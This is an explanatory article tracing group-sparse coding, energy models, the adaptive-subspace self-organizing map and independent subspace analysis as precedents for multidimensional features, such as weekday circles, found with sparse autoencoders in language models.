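# Group-Sparse Coding and Independent Subspace Analysis as Precedents for Multidimensional Features

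## Features that need several directions at once

Group-sparse coding methods describe a piece of data as a sum of a few parts, each of which may use several numbers. Independent subspace analysis, a related method that grew out of work on natural images, looks for parts that vary independently of each other but lets the numbers within a part depend on one another. Statisticians, signal-processing engineers and vision scientists built most of these methods between 1985 and 2012. Since about 2024 the methods have also mattered to researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, because some concepts in those networks seem to need more than one direction to represent them.

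A neural network represents each token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch as a list of numbers, which every layer rewrites. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has 768 entries in the language model GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, and it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Interpretability researchers try to split activations into features, meaning parts that a person can name, such as "this token is a weekday".

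### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for the splitting comes from vision science. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions. In current terms the basis functions are atoms, the full set of atoms is a dictionary, and the list of weights is the code. Writing $x$ for the patch, $d_i$ for the atoms and $a_i$ for the weights, their cost is

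$$E = \Big\| x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i/\sigma).$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term grows when many weights are in use. The scale $\sigma$ is fixed, and for $S$ they tried $-e^{-u^2}$, $\log(1+u^2)$ and $|u|$, with similar results. They found the best weights for each patch, then adjusted the atoms by gradient descent and repeated the process. After training on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, the 192 atoms became small oriented stripes at different positions and scales. Simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex, respond to much the same patterns.

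The sparse coding objective does not limit the number of atoms. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) extends the method to codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Atoms in such an overcomplete dictionary overlap, and one data vector has many possible codes. The sparseness term selects among them.

Overcompleteness matters for neural networks because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores far more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions would then overlap, but this would do little harm as long as few features are active at once. A space has room for many such features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with its dimension.

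A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same recipe to activations. It replaces the search for the best weights with a single pass through an encoder, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and it rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = Dz$ with the atoms as the columns of $D$. Training minimises

$$\| x - Dz \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

or a close variant; some SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest coefficients. Either way the sparsity applies to coefficients one at a time. Each atom stands for one direction, and its coefficient gives the amount.

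### Weekdays on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do activations for the months. A circle lies in a plane, so representing these features takes two directions, contrary to the assumption that each feature has only one.

Any two features together also take two coordinates, so a definition of multidimensional features needs a test for when a pair belongs together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two sets, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of two conditions. The sets may be statistically independent, $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$,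 as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names. Or their joint distribution may be a mixture of disjoint pieces, one of lower dimension than the whole, as when each dog breed has its own axis. A multidimensional feature is one that is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle form such a feature, because at every rotation one coordinate determines the other up to its sign.

Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues relaxed it into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, which measures how dependent they remain when rotated to be as independent as possible. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a single thin band. A good candidate for a multidimensional feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

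To find candidates, they clustered the atoms of SAEs. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty discourages two atoms from firing together on every input, so training will tend to fill a plane with many atoms at small angles to one another. They grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time with all other atoms set to zero, and gave each resulting cloud of points two scores. In GPT-2 small, roughly 25,000 atoms gave 1,000 clusters, and the ones for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. The ranking depends somewhat on how the two scores are combined, and another method put months at 105th. In Mistral 7B they looked through about 2,000 clusters by hand and recognised only days and months. They say they do not know why they found so few.

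Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, and answered only 8 and 10 correctly. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the activation at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over prompts. In early layers, this edit shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane derived from the SAE clusters also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the old answer's score minus the new one's averaged −2.01, against −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the task.

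Engels and colleagues took the circles to be the basic unit of computation in these tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues traced the sums through the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B and found ordinary base-10 addition. The model turns "six months after August" into 6 + 8 = 14 and only then maps 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the internal state from the prompt "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model tended to answer February. They found the circle at the month's name, but at the final token, where layer 18 does the adding, they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. These findings are compatible with the earlier edits, which changed a day before the addition took place. But they suggest that at least this model uses the circle to store the operand and the result, and does the arithmetic elsewhere.

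The other paper, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), examines the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had seen "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday, which hinted that the model represents time continuously around the circle. The paper reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along the line of one of them, by a fifth to a quarter of the radius at an even split, rather than onto the arc between them.

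The weekdays look like seven spokes in a plane, with distance from the centre reflecting how definitely the text refers to that day. This weakens the case against single directions, because seven atoms, one per spoke, would describe the days efficiently and lose only their shared plane and their order. A quantity that varies continuously would be stronger evidence against single directions. Colour is the obvious candidate, but Gupta and colleagues left it for later work. The geometry that follows assumes an idealised circle on which every angle can occur.

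### What single directions do to a circle

Two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$ exactly describe a point at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius $r$, and both coefficients are nonzero at all but four angles. The penalty $|z_1| + |z_2|$ varies from $r$ on an axis to about $1.41r$ halfway between the axes, although every point is equally far from the centre. Olshausen and Field designed their penalty to behave this way, so that activity spread over two coefficients would be penalized more than the same amount on one. This is sensible for two unrelated features, but on a circle it penalizes some angles more than others only because of where the axes lie. They also pointed out that the penalty amounts to a prior belief that the coefficients are independent, which the two coordinates of a circle cannot be.

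The alternative is to let one atom fire at a time, with each covering an arc of the circle. With $N$ evenly spaced atoms and non-negative coefficients, the worst error is $r\sin(\pi/N)$. That is 43% of the radius for seven atoms and 26% for twelve, and getting it down to 1% takes about 315. Engels and colleagues saw both solutions when they trained small SAEs on points from a circle. An SAE with two atoms used both on every input and needed an offset to recentre the result. With ten, the atoms spread around the circle and a subset fired on each input, and no placement of the atoms was more natural than another.

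Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved the general version of this result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a feature of length $t$ fills $m$ dimensions and at most $k < m$ atoms may fire on it, the number of atoms needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(m-k)/k}$. With one active atom, this rate is $t/\varepsilon$ for the circle, consistent with the count above, and $(t/\varepsilon)^2$ for a three-dimensional feature.

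Allowing enough atoms to fire removes this pressure, but the penalty itself creates another. Suppose the dictionary already contains two perpendicular atoms that span the plane. A point at 45 degrees to both, at distance $r$ from the origin, has a penalty of $1.41\lambda r$ with those atoms, but would have a penalty of only $\lambda r$ if the dictionary also had an atom along the diagonal. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding any such in-between direction strictly lowers the average loss when the penalty is not too strong, even though the dictionary can't reconstruct anything new. Their proof assumes the absolute-value penalty and the best possible code for each input, and they do not claim the result for SAEs that keep the $k$ largest coefficients.

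Real SAEs show feature splitting, in which one feature is spread over several atoms that each cover part of it. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 atoms that respond to month names in the Mistral 7B dictionary from Engels and colleagues, and the 12 that contribute most to the months carry only 28% of the total activation in that set. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and rebuilt curves for concepts such as days, colours and years from a growing number of atoms. The fit kept improving well past the number of dimensions the curves occupy. The atoms were partly redundant and covered overlapping stretches of the curves, which puts these SAEs between using a few atoms to span a whole curve and giving each atom its own stretch.

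The same paper gives a reason why clustering by cosine similarity may miss features that need several directions. Two atoms that span a plane cleanly are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero and the method puts them in separate clusters. In a check on the top three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, cosine similarity failed to sort the atoms by concept, while statistics on which atoms fire together did much better. The check covered only nine atoms, but this weakness may partly explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles.

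### A sum of subspaces

If some features are planes, the model of an activation has to change accordingly. Engels and colleagues, Dalili and Mahdavi, and Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, all write down versions of the same one:

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} V_g z_g + \varepsilon.$$

Each group $g$ has a matrix $V_g$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the feature's subspace. The short vector $z_g$ gives the position inside that subspace, $S$ is the small set of groups active on this input, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For the weekdays, $V_g$ has two columns and $z_g = (r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$. If every $V_g$ has one column, the model reduces to ordinary superposition. There can be more subspaces than would fit at right angles to one another, provided that no direction in one lies close to a direction in another. Engels and colleagues prove that the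 number that fits still grows exponentially with the dimension of the whole space, although the rate they can guarantee falls with the square of the subspaces' dimension. Fel and colleagues rightly call the model a hypothesis about activations. It also leaves out some of the structure in the weekday data, because it describes the plane but not the circle within it.

The columns of $V_g$ are arbitrary. Take any rotation $Q$ of the coordinates inside the group, and

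$$V_g z_g = (V_g Q)(Q^\top z_g).$$

After the rotation, the columns are still perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane, and $x$ is unchanged. One axis may point at Monday or halfway between Thursday and Friday, and the reconstruction error is the same. Statistical independence cannot be used to choose the axes either, since an irreducible feature by definition has no rotation that makes its coordinates independent. Two training runs can therefore return different atoms for the same subspace, which Bhalla and colleagues offer as a partial explanation for why SAE dictionaries change from run to run.

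Rotation changes $\sum_i |z_i|$, the quantity that an SAE penalises, but not the Euclidean length $\|z_g\|$, called the group norm. Fel and colleagues conclude that a penalty that doesn't depend on the choice of axes can depend on the group only through this length. Penalising $\sum_g \|z_g\|$, or the number of groups where the length is not zero, gives group sparsity, in which few groups are active but the code can use every coordinate of an active group without extra penalty.

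Interpretability researchers began training dictionaries on this principle only recently, but the group norm it relies on is older. Vision scientists used it first, and statisticians and signal-processing engineers later came to it separately. In 1985, vision scientists used the square of the norm, the pooled energy of a set of filters, to model neurons whose response does not depend on the exact position of a stripe. Olshausen and Field ended their 1996 paper by naming the strongly nonlinear neurons further along the visual pathway as an unsolved problem for their method. Statisticians and signal-processing engineers started from regression and signal recovery, where some variables only make sense if they enter or leave a model together. They worked out when such groups can be recovered and how much a wrong grouping worsens the results.

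## Energy models and invariance from pooled squares, 1985–1996

The primary visual cortex has two main kinds of neurons that respond to oriented edges and stripes. A simple cell acts roughly as a linear filter, taking a weighted sum of the light in a small patch of the visual field, with positive weights along some strips and negative weights along the strips beside them. A bright bar excites the cell when it lies on a positive strip and inhibits it when it lies on a negative one. A complex cell also responds to one orientation, but the edge can fall anywhere within a small region. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, name two properties that distinguish complex cells. The first is phase invariance, where the response stays the same when the stripes slide along or when light and dark swap places. The second is a limited shift invariance,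 where the response survives small movements of the whole pattern.

No single linear filter can be phase invariant. If $x$ is an image patch with its average brightness subtracted, swapping light and dark gives $-x$. A filter with weights $w$ responds to these with $w \cdot x$ and $-w \cdot x$, which are equal only if both are zero. Any model of a complex cell therefore needs a nonlinear step.

### Two filters a quarter-cycle apart

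In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) modelled how people see movement. When a grating of stripes drifts past a linear filter at constant speed, the filter's output swings between positive and negative, and a black bar and a white bar moving the same way give opposite outputs. Adelson and Bergen wanted a response that stays constant as long as the motion does, like that of many complex cells that respond to one direction of motion. They got it by squaring the outputs of two filters and adding the squares.

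To see why this works, take a one-dimensional grating $\cos(kx - \varphi)$, where $k$ sets the width of the stripes and the phase $\varphi$ sets where they fall. One filter is a cosine under a bell-shaped window, $g(x)\cos(kx)$, and the other is a sine under the same window, $g(x)\sin(kx)$. Functions of this kind are Gabor functions. The cosine filter's response is

$$\int g(x)\cos(kx)\cos(kx-\varphi)\,dx = \tfrac12\cos\varphi\int g(x)\,dx + \tfrac12\int g(x)\cos(2kx-\varphi)\,dx.$$

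The last integral is nearly zero if the window is wide enough, because the integrand's rapid positive and negative swings cancel. The remaining term is proportional to $\cos\varphi$. The same steps give $\sin\varphi$ for the sine filter. The responses at four phases, scaled to a maximum of 1, are as follows.

| Phase | Cosine filter | Sine filter | Squares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
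| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 + 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each filter's response varies between −1 and 1 as the stripes slide, but the sum of the squared responses stays at 1 because $\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi = 1$. A shift of 180° swaps the light and dark stripes, which reverses the sign of both responses but leaves their squares unchanged. Engineers call two such filters a quadrature pair, and Adelson and Bergen called the sum of squares the energy.

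The sum is constant only to the extent that the phase-dependent terms cancel. If the window is a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a third of the stripe period, the energy varies with phase by less than 0.1%. With a window half as wide, the energy varies between 0.79 and 1.24.

Adelson and Bergen applied the pair to motion by drawing a moving bar on a diagram with position on one axis and time on the other. The bar becomes a slanted strip, and its slant depends on its speed, so detecting motion amounts to detecting orientation in this diagram. A neuron that does this directly would be hard to build, because it would need a different time course at every position in its field. They got around this by combining simpler filters, each the product of a pattern in space and a time course. For pure waves, the combination follows from the identities

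$$\cos(kx-\omega t) = \cos kx\cos\omega t + \sin kx\sin\omega t,$$
$$\sin(kx-\omega t) = \sin kx\cos\omega t - \cos kx\sin\omega t.$$

These two sums form a quadrature pair for rightward motion. Reversing the sign between the two terms of each sum gives a pair for leftward motion. Four product filters thus yield two pairs, although each filter alone responds equally to both directions. This is an early example of a recurring difficulty in grouping coefficients, which is that the measurements must be combined in the right way before grouping them makes sense.

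With realistic filters instead of pure waves, the two filters in each pair were only approximately a quarter-cycle apart, and Adelson and Bergen described the resulting energy as "a fairly good measure". Their 1985 paper compared the model with complex cells qualitatively. Both respond steadily to a steady drift, whatever the polarity of the stripes.

### Length as presence, angle as position

The energy has a geometric meaning. Treat a patch as a vector $x$, scale both filters to unit length, and make them the two columns of a matrix $V$. The cosine filter is symmetric about its centre and the sine filter is antisymmetric, so they are perpendicular. The two responses are the coordinates $z = V^\top x$, and the energy is

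$$(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2 = \|V^\top x\|^2 = \|VV^\top x\|^2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the filters. The vector $VV^\top x$ is the projection of the patch onto the plane that the filters span, so the energy is the squared length of that projection. Its square root is the group norm. Adelson and Bergen suggested a square root after the sum, for the practical reason that it keeps the outputs within a reasonable range.

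The energy, like any group norm, does not depend on the choice of axes within the plane. If the filters sit at phases of 45° and 135° instead of 0° and 90°, the responses to a grating at a phase of 30° change from 0.87 and 0.50 to 0.97 and −0.26, and their squares still add up to 1.

The two responses together contain more information than the energy alone. Suppose a patch gives responses of 1.2 and 1.6, which form a vector with length 2.0 and angle 53°. If the stripes slide by a quarter of a cycle, the responses become −1.6 and 1.2, so the length stays at 2.0 and the angle moves to 143°. If the contrast halves instead, the responses become 0.6 and 0.8, so the length falls to 1.0 and the angle stays at 53°. The length indicates how much of this orientation and stripe width the patch contains, and the angle indicates where the stripes lie.

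A group in a dictionary can be read the same way. The group norm indicates whether the feature is present, and the position inside the subspace indicates which version. For the circle of weekdays, the length corresponds to how definitely the text refers to a day, and the angle to which day it is. Fel and colleagues, who trace their group-sparse dictionaries back to the energy model, also distinguish which features are active from where the activation lies within each feature. They later apply this reading to curve-sensitive neurons in InceptionV1, an image network.

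In the energy model, the norm grows with contrast and also depends on how well the pattern fits the filters, so it measures presence only loosely. With a round window whose standard deviation is a third of the stripe period, turning a grating by 30° cuts the norm to 56% of its value. Lowering the contrast of an aligned grating to 56% has the same effect. Adelson and Bergen faced this ambiguity in estimating speed, where a weak response could mean low contrast or the wrong speed. They suggested comparing several units with different tuning, because a change of contrast multiplies all the responses by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. The corresponding precaution for a dictionary is to compare a weakly active group's norm with those of groups whose subspaces are nearby, before concluding that the group marks a faint instance of its own feature.

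### What the pooled response loses

A complex cell in this model outputs only the energy, which does not determine the phase. All four rows of the table above have an energy of 1, so a decoder given only energies could not draw the stripes in the right place. The lost information can matter even for motion. Adelson and Bergen note that Watson and Ahumada, who had built a related model from linear filters, discussed computing velocity from the oscillations that pooling removes. A dictionary that has to reconstruct its input therefore needs the norm to decide which groups are active and the individual coefficients to place the feature within each group.

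Pooling also gives invariance only to changes that stay inside the subspace. Sliding the grating by a phase angle $\delta$ rotates the responses within the plane from $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ to $(\cos(\varphi+\delta), \sin(\varphi+\delta))$, which preserves their length. Turning the grating moves it out of the plane, and at 90° the energy is close to zero. The same limit applies to shifts of a small pattern. As an edge moves across the window, the energy rises and then falls smoothly, because the window covers only part of the image.

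A larger group is more invariant but less selective. Combining the quadrature pairs for vertical and horizontal stripes into one four-dimensional group would give it the same norm for either orientation. But a subspace contains every weighted sum of its members, so the group would respond just as strongly to a plaid made of both. A single quadrature pair avoids this problem because any weighted sum of a sine and a cosine with the same stripe width is a shifted sinusoid of that width. A linear subspace therefore describes a grating in every phase exactly, but most other families of patterns only approximately.

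Adelson and Bergen chose the filter pairs by hand, matching sine with cosine, and used Gabor functions for mathematical convenience. This is reasonable when the correct pairing is a known fact about waves, but finding unknown features requires a procedure that determines which directions belong together.

### Learning the subspaces from moving patterns

The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen proposed one such procedure in the mid-1990s by adapting his earlier self-organizing map (Kohonen 1996, *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*). In the original map, units sit on a grid and each stores one vector. For every input, the unit with the closest vector wins, and the winner and its neighbours on the grid move their vectors towards the input, so that nearby units come to represent similar things. The adaptive-subspace version replaces each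 vector with a small set of perpendicular vectors of length one that span a subspace. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (1999) explain that each unit can consist of a linear input layer followed by a quadratic neuron, which is the structure of the energy model.

The training data arrive in short episodes. An episode is a handful of versions of the same pattern, for example a patch of an image displaced by several small amounts. One unit has to win the whole episode. Nong (2012), in *A principal components analysis self-organizing neural network model and computational experiment*, sets out the steps. If $\hat{x}_i(t)$ is the projection of the episode's sample $x(t)$ onto the subspace of unit $i$, the winner is

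$$c = \arg\max_i \sum_{t \in S} \|\hat{x}_i(t)\|^2,$$

where $S$ is the episode. The winner is therefore the unit with the largest total energy. Because a sample's squared length is the sum of its squared projection and its squared error, this is also the unit with the smallest total squared error. Then, for each sample in turn, every basis vector $b$ of the winner and its neighbours changes to

$$b \leftarrow \left(I + \lambda h \frac{x x^\top}{\|\hat{x}\|\,\|x\|}\right) b.$$

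Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $h$ shrinks with distance from the winner on the grid. Since $xx^\top b$ equals $(x \cdot b)\,x$, the update adds to each basis vector a multiple of the sample, in proportion to their overlap. For instance, suppose a unit has the single basis vector $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sample is $(1, 0)$ and $\lambda h$ is 0.3. The projection has length 0.6, so the component along the sample grows by a factor of 1.5 and the vector becomes $(0.9, 0.8)$. Its angle to the sample drops from 53° to 42°. One further step shrinks each entry towards zero by a small fraction of its latest change, which removes spurious small entries. Another makes the basis vectors perpendicular and of unit length again.

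Training on episodes groups the right directions into each subspace. Suppose the training data contain only four patterns, a vertical and a horizontal grating that each appear in cosine and sine phase, and there are two units with two-dimensional subspaces. If the patterns arrive singly, the units can represent all four without error under any pairing, including one that joins the vertical cosine to the horizontal cosine. If an episode instead slides the vertical grating from cosine to sine phase, a unit that holds the vertical pair captures both patches completely, but under the mixed pairing each unit captures one patch and misses the other. Because a single unit must win the whole episode, training favours the pairing that Adelson and Bergen had imposed by hand.

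Kohonen found that randomly displaced or moving patterns produced sets of filters that were invariant to translation, although he had assumed no mathematical form for them. Rotating or zooming the pictures during training produced other kinds of filter instead. Kohonen, Kaski and Lappalainen (1997), in *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM*, added that when the input contains several kinds of transformation, different subsets of units specialise in each. These results are good evidence that a learning rule can find the subspaces.

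Zhang and colleagues judged Kohonen's original rule computationally demanding and prone to instability, and replaced each unit with a small nonlinear autoencoder. They trained one map for each of the ten digits, assigned each handwritten digit to the map that reconstructed it best, and classified over 97% of 10,000 test digits correctly. Their result is better evidence about subspaces as descriptions of digits than about Kohonen's rule, because they changed the rule and trained each map on a single labelled class. Applied naively, the rotation in Kohonen's rule takes computation that grows with the square of the input dimension, but *On the Basis Updating Rule of Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)* gives an equivalent form whose computation grows only linearly.

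A more serious limitation is that the map represents each episode with a single unit. In the sum-of-subspaces model, this means allowing only one active group per input, so the map cannot represent a patch as the sum of a vertical and a horizontal grating.

The choice of episodes also determines much of the result, because whoever prepares them decides which changes count as versions of the same thing. For a language model, an episode might be a set of prompts that are identical except for the weekday they name, and only a researcher who already suspected a weekday feature would think to write them. Hyvärinen and Hoyer raised a related objection to Kohonen's results on images, arguing that shift invariance emerged only because he took consecutive patches from nearby locations. Their own model learned its groups of filters from the statistics of single patches taken at random positions.

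## Independent subspace analysis and topographic ICA on natural images, 1998–2001

Hyvärinen and Hoyer did not need sequences of moving patterns to group filters, because two filters for the same stripes at different phases tend to respond strongly to the same patches, even when their responses are uncorrelated. Their method builds on independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding a basis that makes the coordinates of the data as statistically independent as possible.

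### Finding axes by independence

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, introduce ICA with a room in which two people talk at once and two microphones record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances. If $x$ lists the recordings at one moment, $s$ the voices and $A$ the weights, then

$$x = As.$$

Only $x$ is available, but values of $x$ from many moments are enough to estimate both $A$ and $s$, provided that the voices vary independently and are not Gaussian. For images, $x$ lists the pixels of a patch, the columns of $A$ are atoms and $s$ is the code. Basic ICA has as many atoms as dimensions and no noise, so the inverse matrix $W = A^{-1}$ gives the code as $s = Wx$. Each row $w_i$ of $W$ is a filter, and its response is one component. The data do not determine the order or scale of the components. For example,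 doubling a voice and halving its column of $A$ leaves the recordings unchanged. Researchers therefore set each component's variance to 1, which fixes the scale up to sign.

Correlations settle about half of the unknowns in $A$. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the coordinates of the data uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Let $x$ now stand for the whitened data and $A$ for the correspondingly changed matrix. Then

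$$I = E[xx^\top] = A\,E[ss^\top]A^\top = AA^\top,$$

so the columns of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the filters. A general matrix in $n$ dimensions has $n^2$ free entries, but an orthogonal one has only $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom. With 160 dimensions, the number falls from 25,600 to 12,720.

The remaining unknown is essentially a rotation, which correlations cannot determine because white data stay white under every rotation. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the difference between uncorrelated and independent variables with four equally likely points, (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, but a nonzero value of one forces the other to be zero. Rotating the axes by 45° changes the points' coordinates to (±0.71, ±0.71), with all four sign combinations equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent.

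ICA finds such axes by looking for responses that are far from Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. A filter that mixes several components therefore gives a more Gaussian response than a filter that isolates one. A simple measure is the kurtosis, $E[y^4] - 3$ for a response $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a sparse variable, which is usually near zero and occasionally large. If a filter combines two components with weights $q_1$ and $q_2$, where $q_1^2 + q_2^2 = 1$, then

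$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = q_1^4\,\mathrm{kurt}(s_1) + q_2^4\,\mathrm{kurt}(s_2).$$

If both components have a kurtosis of 3, the filter's response has a kurtosis of 3 when the filter isolates one of them and 1.5 when it mixes them equally. The four points above are flatter than a Gaussian instead of sparser, and their kurtosis falls from −1 to −2 as the axes rotate to the independent position.

A few extreme observations can dominate the kurtosis, so many researchers use maximum likelihood instead. They choose a density $f$ for the components and maximise

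$$\sum_t \sum_i \log f(w_i \cdot x_t) + T\log|\det W|$$

over $T$ data points. The last term is zero when the filters are perpendicular unit vectors. The density need not be accurate, as long as it is correctly sparser or flatter than a Gaussian. For the Laplace density, $\log f(s)$ is $-\sqrt2\,|s|$ plus a constant, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum of absolute responses. This is the penalty of a sparse autoencoder, but perpendicular filters take the place of the reconstruction error.

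Gaussian components defeat all of these methods. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance 1 is

$$p(s_1,s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\Big),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Every rotation gives the same density and independent coordinates, so no amount of data can reveal the original axes. ICA tolerates one Gaussian component, because the other components determine its axis.

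### Components with several coordinates

In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) allowed components to be vectors. He grouped the coordinates of $s$ into tuples that are independent of one another, while coordinates within a tuple may be dependent. He applied this to electrical recordings of the heartbeats of a pregnant woman and her fetus, and described the mother's signal with a two-dimensional component and the fetus's with a one-dimensional component.

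Grouping the columns of $A$ in the same way gives

$$x = \sum_q V_q s_q,$$

where $V_q$ holds the columns for tuple $q$ and $s_q$ its coordinates. This is the sum-of-subspaces model without noise, except that no component has to be exactly zero. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, point out that even after whitening, the data determine the tuples only up to their order and a rotation inside each one.

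One can state the goal without assuming a particular density. Since the total entropy of whitened data is the same for every rotation, making the tuples as independent as possible means minimising $\sum_q H(s_q)$, the sum of their joint entropies. Much of the theoretical work on the problem is about estimating these multidimensional entropies. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, by Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, reports that Cardoso's numerical experiments led him to suspect that one could run ordinary ICA and then sort its components into tuples.

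### A density that depends only on the norm

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, avoided estimating entropies by choosing the density in advance. They combined Cardoso's tuples with Kohonen's subspaces and assumed that the density of each tuple depends only on its length, in the same way for every tuple. The resulting method is independent subspace analysis (ISA). If $S_q$ is the set of filters in tuple $q$, the log-likelihood is

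$$\log L(W) = \sum_{t}\sum_{q} G\Big(\sum_{i\in S_q}(w_i\cdot x_t)^2\Big) + T\log|\det W|.$$

The argument of $G$ is a sum of squared filter responses, the same pooled energy as in Adelson and Bergen's model. Hyvärinen and Hoyer used the function $G(y) = -\alpha\sqrt{y} + \beta$, which corresponds to a density proportional to $\exp(-\alpha\|s_q\|)$. If each of the $k$ coordinates in a tuple has variance 1, then $\alpha = \sqrt{k+1}$. When $k=1$, this is the Laplace density above.

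The constants do not affect the best filters, so the whole problem becomes

$$\min_W \sum_t \sum_q \|W_q x_t\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad WW^\top = I,$$

where the rows of $W_q$ are the filters in tuple $q$. The quantity to be minimised is the sum of group norms, the group-sparsity penalty that researchers now use for some dictionaries on activations. There is no reconstruction error because the constraint already guarantees perfect reconstruction. It also stops the filters from shrinking to zero or all becoming the same.

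Perpendicular filters preserve the length of each patch, so the sum of the squared group norms is the same for every $W$. The sum of the norms themselves is lower when a few groups hold most of the energy. For example, if a patch has total energy 4 and one of two groups holds all of it, the norms are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. If the groups share the energy equally, both norms are 1.41, and the sum is 2.83.

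This is enough to find the pairings that Kohonen used episodes to find. Suppose each patch now shows only one grating, vertical or horizontal, at a random phase $\varphi$. A vertical patch of length 1 has responses $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ on the two vertical filters and zero on the two horizontal ones. If the vertical filters form a group, the norms always add up to 1. If each group contains one vertical and one horizontal filter, the norms are $|\cos\varphi|$ and $|\sin\varphi|$, which add up to 1.27 on average. The correct pairing therefore has the smaller average sum, even though no patch shows a moving grating. Distinguishing the pairings requires the intermediate phases, because with only pure cosine and sine phases the norms would add up to exactly 1 for both.

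### One update of the filters

The gradient rule changes each filter in proportion to

$$\Delta w_i \propto E\big[x\,(w_i\cdot x)\,g(\|W_q x\|^2)\big],$$

where $g$ is the derivative of $G$, here $-\alpha/(2\sqrt{y})$. For one patch, an update begins by computing all filter responses and the norm of each group. The rule then subtracts a multiple of the patch from every filter. The multiple is the filter's response divided by its group's norm, times a small step size. Finally, an orthogonalisation step replaces $W$ by $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$, which makes the filters perpendicular unit vectors again.

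Suppose a patch gives responses of 1.2 and 1.6 in one group and 0.6 and 0.8 in another, with norms of 2.0 and 1.0. Dividing each response by its group's norm gives 0.6 and 0.8 in both groups. The rule therefore pushes both groups away from the patch equally hard, which reduces the weaker group's response by a larger proportion. With a step size of 0.1, the norms after orthogonalisation are 2.06 and 0.88. Their sum falls from 3.00 to 2.94, while the sum of their squares stays at 5. The strong group has turned towards the patch and the weak group away from it. The full algorithm averages the changes over many patches before each orthogonalisation, so a group's final subspace is a compromise among the patches on which it is strong.

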